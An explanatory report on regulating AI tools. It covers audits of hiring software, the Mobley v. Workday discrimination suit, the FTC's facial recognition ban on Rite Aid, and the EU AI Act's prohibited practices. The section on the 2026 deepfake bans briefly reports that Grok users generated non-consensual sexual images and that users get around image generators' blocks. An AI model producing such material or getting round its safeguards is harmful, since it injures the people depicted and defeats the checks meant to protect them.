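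Better audits may also give companies more reason to avoid them. Around three in ten factories in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, usually claiming that the rule did not apply to them, even though the penalty could be closure. The reform did not noticeably change this share. New York employers can exempt themselves more easily, so assigning auditors at random would help only after the city had identified which employers need one.

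Finally, companies in Gujarat had reason to fear the regulator that received the auditors' reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten. If New York adopted the whole reform and changed nothing else, its published impact ratios would probably become more accurate, but employers would still not have to act on them. The reform would also need a regulator able to stop a tool and willing to act on moderate violations. Otherwise, companies might improve only the worst tools.

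## Mobley v. Workday: discrimination suits as a check on a vendor's own testing

Factories in Gujarat feared an honest audit because a regulator could cut off their electricity. With American hiring software, the threat can come from a rejected applicant, who can sue under civil rights laws decades older than the software. A court can then order a company to hand over evidence, pay damages and change its practices. The leading test of this approach is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

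### One applicant and more than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. One vacancy at Hewlett Packard allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract job he was already doing there. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

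Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023. He alleged intentional and disparate-impact discrimination based on race, age and disability. Three more named plaintiffs have since joined, and the case now includes sex discrimination claims.

Mobley's rejections alone do little to prove that Workday's tools are biased. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, a rate of about 7.6%. Someone with a 7.6% chance of an offer each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of failing 100 times in a row, but with a 3% chance each time, that rises to about 1 in 21. A long run of failures could therefore reflect a biased tool, strong competition or a poor choice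 of vacancies. To separate these explanations, Mobley needs the results of thousands of other applicants, which only Workday and its customers hold.

### Why a software vendor can be liable

Federal job discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview.

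Lin had asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool would not know, so they would have no intent to discriminate. If the vendor were not liable either, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject the older ones, Lin said, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its software takes no part in the decision.

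This limit gives vendors a reason to present their tools as passive. Workday has argued that it does not recommend candidates or screen them out, although its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". A vendor could also leave more settings to employers, which would shift responsibility to them even though they know less about how the tool works.

The 2024 order did not find that Workday had discriminated. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would make a plausible case. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley offered no facts suggesting Workday intended its tools to disadvantage anyone. Mobley may ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges.

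### A notice to older applicants

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, if three conditions hold:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
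- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

A "low" score from Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting, could meet the second condition. Applicants do not have to show they were qualified, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still affect any damages.

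Workday objected that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people, because its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from learning about the case. She again made no finding of bias. The standard for a notice is low, and Workday kept the right to challenge the group once both sides had gathered evidence.

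More than 15,000 people joined, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions on race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of people. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

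| Question | Plaintiffs' position | Workday's position | The court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the software help decide who advances? | Yes, employers delegate screening to it | No, customers make every decision | Plausible enough for the case to continue |
| Does it disadvantage protected groups? | Yes, partly because it learns from employers' existing staff | No, it assesses qualifications | No finding |
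| Did Workday intend this? | Yes, in the original claims | No | Lin dismissed these claims in 2024 |
| Can applicants sue together? | Yes, one system affected them all | No, features and settings differ between employers | A preliminary yes for age, with a fuller decision due after March 2027 |

Some of Workday's objections look serious. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. A weaker objection is that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail at every employer, so a few people's experiences could not reveal a moderate bias.

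### What Workday's certificates cover

While defending the case, Workday obtained outside approval of how it manages AI. In June 2025 Workday (2025) announced that Schellman had certified it to the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and that Coalfire, a cybersecurity company, had attested that its programme aligned with NIST's risk framework. Workday said these evaluations validated its commitment to responsible AI, "including fairness testing".

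A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the risks and effects of its AI, put people in charge of managing them, monitor the results and correct problems. The certifier checks a sample of records and interviews staff to see whether the company follows these routines. This is external review, and it could expose a company that claims to assess risks but never does. But the company sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept, and the standard sets no limit on the gap in outcomes between groups.

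Suppose a vendor's policy requires an annual bias test and a committee meeting whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.8. This year's ratio for women is 0.7. The committee meets, decides that the tool predicts performance well enough to justify the gap, and records its reasons. A certifier could conclude that the review process worked as designed, even though a court could find that the tool's scores had little to do with the job, which would make the gap unlawful.

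Workday's certificate dates from 2025, but the applications in the case go back to 2020, so it cannot show how the tools scored people before then. It also cannot show what happened after individual employers chose their settings. Colorado's abandoned safe harbour would have given some legal weight to following a framework like the one behind the certificate, but the federal discrimination laws have no equivalent.

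### Why liability can encourage or discourage testing

A company that may have to pay for discrimination has a reason to find it before plaintiffs do. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 20% chance its tool is unlawfully biased. If it is, the vendor can expect claims from future applicants to cost it $5 million. A test costs $100,000 and a repair costs $500,000.

*Not testing: 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million*

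*Testing, and repairing if necessary: $100,000 + 0.2 × $500,000 = $200,000*

The vendor should test. But if it has already used the tool for several years, a bad result could also help past applicants to sue. If such a result would add $6 million to the expected cost of their claims, the calculation changes:

*Testing a tool already in use: $200,000 + 0.2 × $6 million = $1.4 million*

Now the vendor saves $400,000 by not testing. Liability encourages testing most before launch, because there are no past applicants yet, and that is also when a test can do the most good. But a vendor that skips the early test has a growing reason to avoid testing as applicants accumulate.

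One solution is to keep the results secret, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday do this. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the company's bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday did not lose the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Lin upheld the decision in June.

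Legal privilege makes it safer for a company to test its tools for bias, but it limits how anyone can use the results. Workday restricted the results to people who needed them to give legal advice. If a company keeps its engineers out of that group, they may never learn what to fix. Applicants can read that the vendor tests its tools and has certified procedures, but they cannot see whether the tools passed.

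Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, warns that a company risks losing the privilege that keeps its tests secret if it tells the court that they found no bias. The firm also expects that routine compliance tests would not be privileged, and advises companies to keep these separate from tests done for legal advice. A company that follows this advice could have two sets of results and show outsiders only one.

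### California's rule on testing

California has tried to encourage anti-bias testing without requiring it. Under employment rules that took effect on 1 October 2025, evidence of such testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the company responded. Testing carefully and fixing any problems should help a company's defence, and ignoring a bad result should hurt it. Neither decides the case, so the rules don't give companies that test a safe harbour.

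This is a better incentive than rewarding a company just for having a test or a plan. It also gives companies a reason to waive privilege, because a company that wants credit for its testing has to reveal what it did. It is less clear whether a court could hold a company's silence against it if the company had tested but claimed privilege.

No court appears to have answered that question as of late November 2026. The main California ruling in the Workday case was about who can be liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that on 22 June Lin let claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She relied on a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, under which an agent is directly liable for its own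 conduct, whether or not the employer is liable too. There was no public sign of a decision that weighed a company's tests under the 2025 rules, and the rules' effect on companies' behaviour is still theoretical.

The June ruling could still matter outside California, because Lin held that the state's law can cover conduct inside California even if the applicant lives elsewhere. California's rules on evidence might therefore influence how a vendor tests a tool it sells nationwide.

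### Who can bring a case

The federal government has largely withdrawn from this kind of enforcement. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order reduced AI enforcement only slightly, because the agencies had done little of it. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that before the order, the EEOC had not brought its own case against an employer's use of AI, though it had filed a brief supporting Mobley. Still, private plaintiffs cannot easily replace the EEOC's power to investigate an employer without first persuading a judge to certify a class.

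An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, but their rights depend partly on where. Lin ruled in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact, but appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta have held the opposite. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal her ruling immediately. A higher court could still reverse it after years of further litigation.

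Private suits also depend on the plaintiffs' lawyers. In January 2026, a week before a major deadline, Mobley's lawyers asked for six more months. Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had received a list of Workday's customers in October but had not demanded documents from any of them, and had apparently left whole sets of evidence unread for months. The lawyers disputed the criticism and said the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans, might join them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

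Better lawyers would still have struggled to get the data. Workday hosts its customers' applicant records, but the magistrate judge found that Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand, so she did not order the company to produce them. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. The plaintiffs won access to official reports on Workday's own workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire. Those reports describe the people Workday employs and don't show which applicants its software scored badly.

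States have filled part of the gap. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Illinois has prohibited discriminatory effects from AI in employment decisions since January 2026. Since October, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use their reliance on AI as a defence, and the state's human rights commission may weigh anti-bias testing when considering a claim. State agencies can investigate individual complaints under these laws, but someone still has to suspect discrimination and complain.

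In another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that the vendor compiled profiles and scores without adequate disclosure, which raises questions under consumer-reporting law. If they win, applicants might not have to prove that a tool was biased before learning that it had scored them, though they would still see only their own scores.

### Can liability replace review before use?

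Liability is harder to avoid than New York City's compulsory audits, which employers can skip by deciding that their tool is exempt. Title VII applies to discriminatory harm whatever the type of software, so an employer or vendor cannot escape it by giving a score less weight on paper. A court can also hold a company to a standard that the company did not write. If the plaintiffs win, one judgment could change a tool that hundreds of employers use, and that prospect may already be making other vendors more careful.

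But liability is a poor substitute for review before use. The age claim covers applications from 2020 onwards, and by the end of 2026 no court had decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage older people. An early test would have been useful whatever the answer. If the tools do disadvantage older people, millions of applicants may have lost a fair chance at a job, and few could ever prove what they lost. Otherwise, Workday has spent years defending a lawful product.

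The two approaches would work better together. A law could require vendors to test a tool before launch and give the results to a regulator. It could also require them to keep the scores and outcomes for each version, along with any information on age, sex and race that applicants agree to provide. Vendors could still get confidential legal advice, but could not use privilege to withhold the required test. Vendors would probably oppose the requirement because applicants could use these records as evidence in a suit, but the records would also help a vendor with a fair tool end a case like Mobley's much sooner.

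## Rite Aid: a five-year ban on facial recognition after safeguards failed

A regulator can often demand a company's records directly, whereas Derek Mobley needs a judge's help to see how Workday's tools scored other applicants. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, investigated Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for shoplifters from about October 2012 to July 2020. In December 2023, the FTC accused the company of using the technology without reasonable safeguards, and Rite Aid settled by accepting a five-year ban on facial recognition.

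Most of what is publicly known about the system comes from the complaint attached to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The complaint quotes Rite Aid's internal documents, but no court tested the allegations. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, while the FTC counted hundreds. In the settlement, the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

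### From a photograph to a phone alert

According to the FTC, the system worked like this:

1. Employees added "persons of interest" to a database, mostly people they believed had stolen or tried to steal from a store. They took pictures from security cameras or with a phone, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video screen.
2. Cameras photographed customers as they entered or moved around the store, and software compared each face with the database.
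3. The software gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score was above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendor, employees received an alert on their phones.
4. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction, which employees had to follow if they believed the match was correct.

The most common instruction in the alerts, "Approach and Identify", meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Other instructions were to watch the customer, escort them to the pharmacy or call 911 at once. Alerts generally left out the confidence score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to them or the media.

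Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. The database grew to at least tens of thousands of people, which would cause false alerts even with good software. If the chance of wrongly matching a customer with any one picture is 1 in 10 million, a store that checks 1,000 customers a day against 20,000 pictures gets about two false alerts daily. If one person who is in the database comes in each week, 14 of every 15 alerts are false. With only 200 pictures of local suspects, the same store would get a false alert about once every 50 days.

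### Safeguards on paper

Rite Aid had written some sensible rules. Pictures in the database needed even lighting, a neutral expression and both ears visible. Employees who operated the system needed one to two hours of training. They had to call out the suspect's name before asking a customer to leave. After Rite Aid changed vendors, they also had to record the outcome of every alert, for instance as a "Bad Match". The FTC alleged that the company enforced these rules poorly or not at all:

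- Many pictures were blurred, badly lit or taken from the wrong angle.
- In nearly all cases, Rite Aid did not check whether employees had received the training, and the training materials barely mentioned false matches.
- By July 2020 most entries in the database had no name for employees to call out.
- Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts.
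- When an alert told employees only to observe or serve a customer, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them.

Rite Aid lacked other safeguards. It did not test the software's accuracy before, during or after its pilot, or check whether errors varied by race or sex. It did not ask its first vendor about accuracy tests, and the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid already knew about false alerts when it switched to a second vendor, but it did not seek test results. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the system listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

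A regulator who read only Rite Aid's rules on picture quality and training might have found them adequate. The failures were visible in the database and in the records of what employees did after an alert, but no outsider had to examine either while the system was running.

### Thousands of false alerts

Employees recorded thousands of bad matches in the system's last eight months. Nobody can calculate the error rate because so many outcomes are missing. Missing data on race and sex similarly made the impact ratios in New York's audits uncertain.

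The locations of the alerts provide more evidence. In the same eight months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the suspect. Some of those suspects may have travelled. But over 2,000 alerts came so soon before or after a distant alert for the same suspect that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

Rite Aid employees in the Bronx added one picture to the facial recognition database on 16 May 2020. By July it had caused more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the chain's total for that period. Over 99% of these alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for less than 3% of the alerts and marked all of those as bad matches, but the picture stayed in the database.

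A false alert led employees to stop and search an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distraught. In another case, employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave after the software matched her with a picture that they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

Rite Aid also used the system more in areas where white people were not the largest racial or ethnic group. These areas had about 20% of its stores but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition, so a store there was about six times as likely to have the system as a store elsewhere: (60/20) ÷ (40/80) = 6. Customers there would have faced more false alerts even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

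Rite Aid's facial recognition system was probably less accurate in some areas than in others. When it announced the settlement, the FTC said that false alerts were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas, where Black or Asian people were the largest group. The complaint supports this indirectly. Alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores than alerts in plurality-white areas, and alerts with low scores were more often wrong. This is good evidence of a difference, but it does not show how large the difference was, which proper testing would have measured.

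### What the order required

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 5 March 2024, banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and set rules for what the company could do afterwards. The order lasts at least 20 years.

| Part of the order | Main requirement | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No facial recognition for security or surveillance in shops or online for five years | The FTC |
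| Deletion | Destroy the pictures and any data or models derived from them within 45 days | Rite Aid, in a sworn statement |
| Monitoring programme | Assess, test and control any other biometric surveillance, and facial recognition after the ban | Rite Aid, with a yearly report to its board |
| Notice and complaints | Tell people when it adds them to a database or acts on an alert, and investigate complaints | Rite Aid |
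| Information security | Protect customers' personal data, including data that vendors hold | An independent assessor approved by the FTC |

The FTC could also demand records, interview willing employees and send investigators posing as customers. Rite Aid's chief executive or another senior manager had to certify compliance every year. The order included no fine and no compensation for customers.

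If a company must delete models as well as the pictures it used improperly, it can't keep software trained on those pictures. The FTC had used this remedy before, for example against the photo app Everalbum in 2021. Losing a model could hurt an AI developer more than a fine would, but it probably did Rite Aid little harm, because the company had bought its system from vendors and switched it off in 2020.

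Rite Aid also had to identify other businesses that had received the pictures or anything derived from them, tell those businesses to delete the material and demand written confirmation. It did not have to contact government bodies, so police could keep any pictures they had received.

### A return to company-run safeguards

From March 2029 Rite Aid could have brought back facial recognition without the FTC's permission, but it would have had to follow the monitoring programme. The programme applied immediately to other biometric surveillance, such as software that recognises people by their voice or walk.

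Before using such a system, and every year afterwards, Rite Aid had to assess the risks and test the system under realistic conditions on people who had agreed to take part. The tests had to measure the error rate and whether it differed significantly by race, sex, age or disability. Employees needed yearly training, including on their tendency to trust a machine's answer, and had to record whether each alert was wrong and how they responded to it.

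Rite Aid had to check at least once a month for pictures linked to two or more wrong alerts, and remove them. It would have had to remove the Bronx picture under this rule, but if the picture's 1,000 alerts came at a steady rate, several hundred could have occurred before the first monthly review.

Rite Aid also could not start or continue using a system without reliable scientific evidence that its results were likely to be accurate. The same applied if the company had reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm, including discrimination, and it could not substantially eliminate the risk in time by changing the programme. Colorado's 2024 Act did not spell out a similar duty to stop. But Rite Aid would have made the initial judgement about its own system, and the order set no maximum error rate.

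An independent assessor would have checked whether thieves could steal customers' facial data, but not whether the software mistook customers for shoplifters. Rite Aid could have hired someone to check the software's accuracy, but the order did not require it to.

An earlier FTC order, issued in 2010, required an outside assessment of Rite Aid's data security every two years, including during the years the company used facial recognition. The order did not require the assessors to check whether the system's matches were right.

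Even on data security, outside assessors' warnings had limited effect. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers told Rite Aid by January 2020 that the company was not consistently rechecking its vendors' security. The consulting firm Protiviti reported the same problem two years later. Rite Aid had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only on request. The 2024 order let the FTC reject an assessor and prohibited assessors from basing findings mainly on management's word, but Rite Aid still had to send only the first assessment automatically.

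### Too late, and then no stores

The order came more than eleven years after Rite Aid began using facial recognition and more than three and a half years after it stopped. The FTC alleged that the company stopped only when it learned that the press was about to report on the system. Television stations had also exposed the problem behind the 2010 order when they found customers' personal information in bins outside Rite Aid pharmacies. In both cases, the press uncovered practices that the company's own controls had failed to stop.

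The FTC argued that a ban was still necessary because Rite Aid had the means and the incentive to start using facial recognition again. That concern was reasonable in 2023, but the company closed too soon to test it. Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled, but this did not block the FTC's case because the law makes an exception for regulators enforcing their powers. The company filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last 89 stores that autumn (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). By then, the ban had been in force for about 19 months.

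The order remained in force after the stores closed, and in January 2026 the FTC's case page for *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation, a corporation* still described the ban as binding. But Rite Aid had no stores left where it could break the ban, so nobody will learn whether its new safeguards would have worked.

The order also binds Rite Aid's "successors and assigns". CVS, another pharmacy chain, now runs 63 former Rite Aid stores, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But a company that buys individual stores does not necessarily become the seller's legal successor, so the ban may not apply to CVS, even in any store where Rite Aid wrongly accused a customer.

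The FTC does not appear to have announced another ban on a retailer's use of facial recognition since then. In December 2024, it settled with IntelliVision, a facial recognition developer, over the company's claims that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The settlement restricted the company's claims but did not limit who could use the software. The FTC has used temporary bans in other areas, such as the five-year ban it announced in January 2025 on General Motors giving drivers' location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies.

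### Banning one company or everyone

A company-specific ban has the advantage of being based on evidence about that company. The FTC relied on a general law against unfair practices and did not claim that every shop must avoid facial recognition. The law prohibits conduct that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Rite Aid's customers could hardly avoid a system they did not know about. A retailer that tested its software and told customers about it might comply with the same law, and might catch more thieves without accusing many innocent people.

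The disadvantage is that the regulator has to find each offender. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* warns that Rite Aid is not the only business that secretly screens its customers. Because the FTC settled, it also did not get a court ruling that would clarify the law for other businesses.

The threat of a ban may be too weak to deter companies from skipping safeguards. Suppose facial recognition saves a chain $1 million a year in stolen goods, and proper safeguards would cost $300,000 a year. Skipping the safeguards for eight years saves $2.4 million. A five-year ban would then cost the chain $3.5 million, because it would lose the $700,000 a year it could have saved after paying for safeguards. If there were no other penalties, the chance of a ban would have to be above about 69% for the safeguards to be worth paying for.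 A chain that had already stopped using the technology would lose nothing from a ban.

A general ban, like the EU's on some biometric uses, would not depend on catching companies one at a time. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that a company that scans everyone who enters its stores treats them all as suspects, and that this burden falls most heavily on people of colour. Better software would not resolve this objection but a ban would, so someone who accepts it has little reason to wait for accuracy tests. However, a general ban would also stop a shop from using facial recognition to identify a person who had repeatedly attacked its staff.

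Legislators could also require every retailer to meet the conditions in Rite Aid's monitoring programme before it scans any customers, and have an independent assessor check the accuracy tests. Temporary bans would then be a penalty for retailers that broke the rules. This approach would protect customers earlier than the FTC did, and careful retailers could still use the technology. Small shops might not be able to afford the testing unless vendors paid for most of it. Each shop would still need its own checks even if the vendor had tested the system, because accuracy also depends on the shop's cameras, pictures and employees.

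## Bans written into law: the EU's prohibited practices and Texas's discrimination rule

The FTC banned facial recognition at one company, years after the alleged failures there began. The EU and Texas have passed bans that apply to everyone. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices by companies and public bodies, in most cases regardless of their safeguards. A Texas law forbids building or using AI in order to discriminate.

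García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the EU banned practices that nobody can use without putting fundamental rights at risk. That description could also fit many systems the Act only classifies as high-risk, so whether a system is banned depends heavily on the exact wording of each ban. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

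### Reading emotions at work

Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, published in February 2025, the workplace ban also covers job applicants, and the exception is too narrow for an employer to use it to monitor staff for general stress or burnout.

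The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. One is that the software is unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The other is that employers and schools have power over the people they would be watching. An employee who needs the job, for example, can hardly refuse to be watched. Better software might fix the unreliability, but it would give employers even more power over staff by letting them read moods accurately.

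A program that detects irritation, boredom or enthusiasm from a voice or face can be illegal in one use and legal in another.

| Use of the program | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A call centre scores its agents' moods | Banned |
| An employer scores applicants' enthusiasm in video interviews | Banned |
| A university checks whether students look bored | Banned |
| The call centre scores its customers' moods | Allowed, but high-risk |
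| An art installation changes a film to suit the viewer's expression | Allowed, but high-risk |
| The call centre analyses the wording of its agents' emails | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |

The ban also does not cover a camera that detects a lorry driver's tiredness, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

The call centre may use software to score customers' voices for emotion, but not agents'. A manager could then rank agents by how many of their customers became angry. The agents would still work under constant emotional surveillance, even though the software never inferred their emotions.

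A company that uses the program on its staff risks the largest fine in the Act. If it uses the program on its customers, it must tell them and obey data protection law, but it does not have to complete a conformity assessment until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

### Sorting people by sensitive traits

A second ban covers systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as their face or voice, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex, age and disability are not on the list, so software that estimates a shopper's age from a photograph is legal, although it may be high-risk.

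The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, and police may still categorise such data. The first exception allows a developer to test for bias by labelling photographs by apparent race and checking that the collection is balanced, as the researchers who tried to certify an emotion recognition system did. The ban also does not cover Meta's method of estimating race, because surnames and postcodes are not biometric data.

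Greater accuracy would not justify software that guesses sexual orientation from faces, and would make it far more dangerous. Random guesses would already insult people and could endanger some of them, but with correct guesses, anyone with a camera could identify gay people who had chosen not to tell others. Those people could not protect themselves by keeping their faces private.

### Predicting crime from a profile

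The third ban covers AI that assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. The preamble's examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

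Some of the harm comes from flagging innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a city of 100,000 will commit a serious violent crime next year. A tool flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which is 4,995 people. About 98% of the people it flags would be innocent. A more accurate tool would flag fewer innocent people, but the legislators' main objection would remain, because they wanted the state to judge people by what they have done. A person also cannot disprove a prediction about something that has not happened.

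Because the ban covers only tools that rely "solely" on a profile, a police force can add a previous arrest and argue that its tool is high-risk rather than banned. The Commission's guidelines try to prevent this by requiring any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful. That helps, but people could still dispute whether an old arrest that led to no charge meets the test. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, which a ban might seem to make unnecessary.

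### A ban that depends on safeguards

*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that in early 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, created many sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus had not covered such images. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council of the EU and the European Parliament added the subject. Since 2 December 2026 Article 5 has contained two more bans, one covering realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other covering child sexual abuse material.

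A developer can break these bans in two ways. It may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. It also may not offer a general system, such as a chatbot or image generator, if both of the following are true:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse.

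The second route makes mitigation part of the ban again. The preamble to the European Union's Omnibus lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing the material. The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" its production, which sounds stricter than "sufficiently reduce".

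Suppose testers send an image generator 1,000 requests for such images, and it blocks 990. That may match the best competitor, but if users make 500,000 similar requests in a month, about 5,000 images will get through. The law does not specify whether a 1% failure rate is low enough. The developer judges this first, as it does under internal control, but the maximum fine is more than twice as high.

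Comparing safeguards with the state of the art gives authorities an outside standard. A developer that omits a filter its competitors use will struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate. The standard is weaker if the whole industry performs badly, and Köver notes that users can get around OpenAI's and Google's blocks.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to regulate. According to Köver, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that making the developers of these models liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. The new rules partly accept this argument by making anyone who removes such a model's safeguards responsible for the altered system. This is fair to the original developer, but it shifts enforcement from a known company to people who may be anonymous.

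The new bans apply to deployers only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material, so generating an image by accident is not a violation. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. If a teenager uses an AI tool to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, the teenager's conduct is therefore a matter for criminal law, though the company that supplied the tool may have broken Article 5.

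### The first day of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, checked the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites, which offer to remove the clothes from people in photographs. Nine were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. In October the sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

Their main safeguard appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up in which the user confirms having consent. This is unlikely to be enough, because the preamble calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured, and a checkbox records only the uploader's claim to have it.

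Proving a violation is still hard. The reporters tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to avoid undressing a real person. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. But the ban on intimate images protects identifiable people, and the woman was not real, so a site could claim that it would have blocked a picture of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legal way to test them with photographs that real people have donated for the purpose.

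One day is too short to judge enforcement, although the sites' operators had known about the deadline since July. A more lasting problem is that many of the businesses involved do not run an AI system. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found eight members, all women, in manipulated sexual images. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier next to a politician's biography or portrait. A gateway page only sends visitors to the tool, so its owner may be outside the ban. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages, and want app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to have their own duties.

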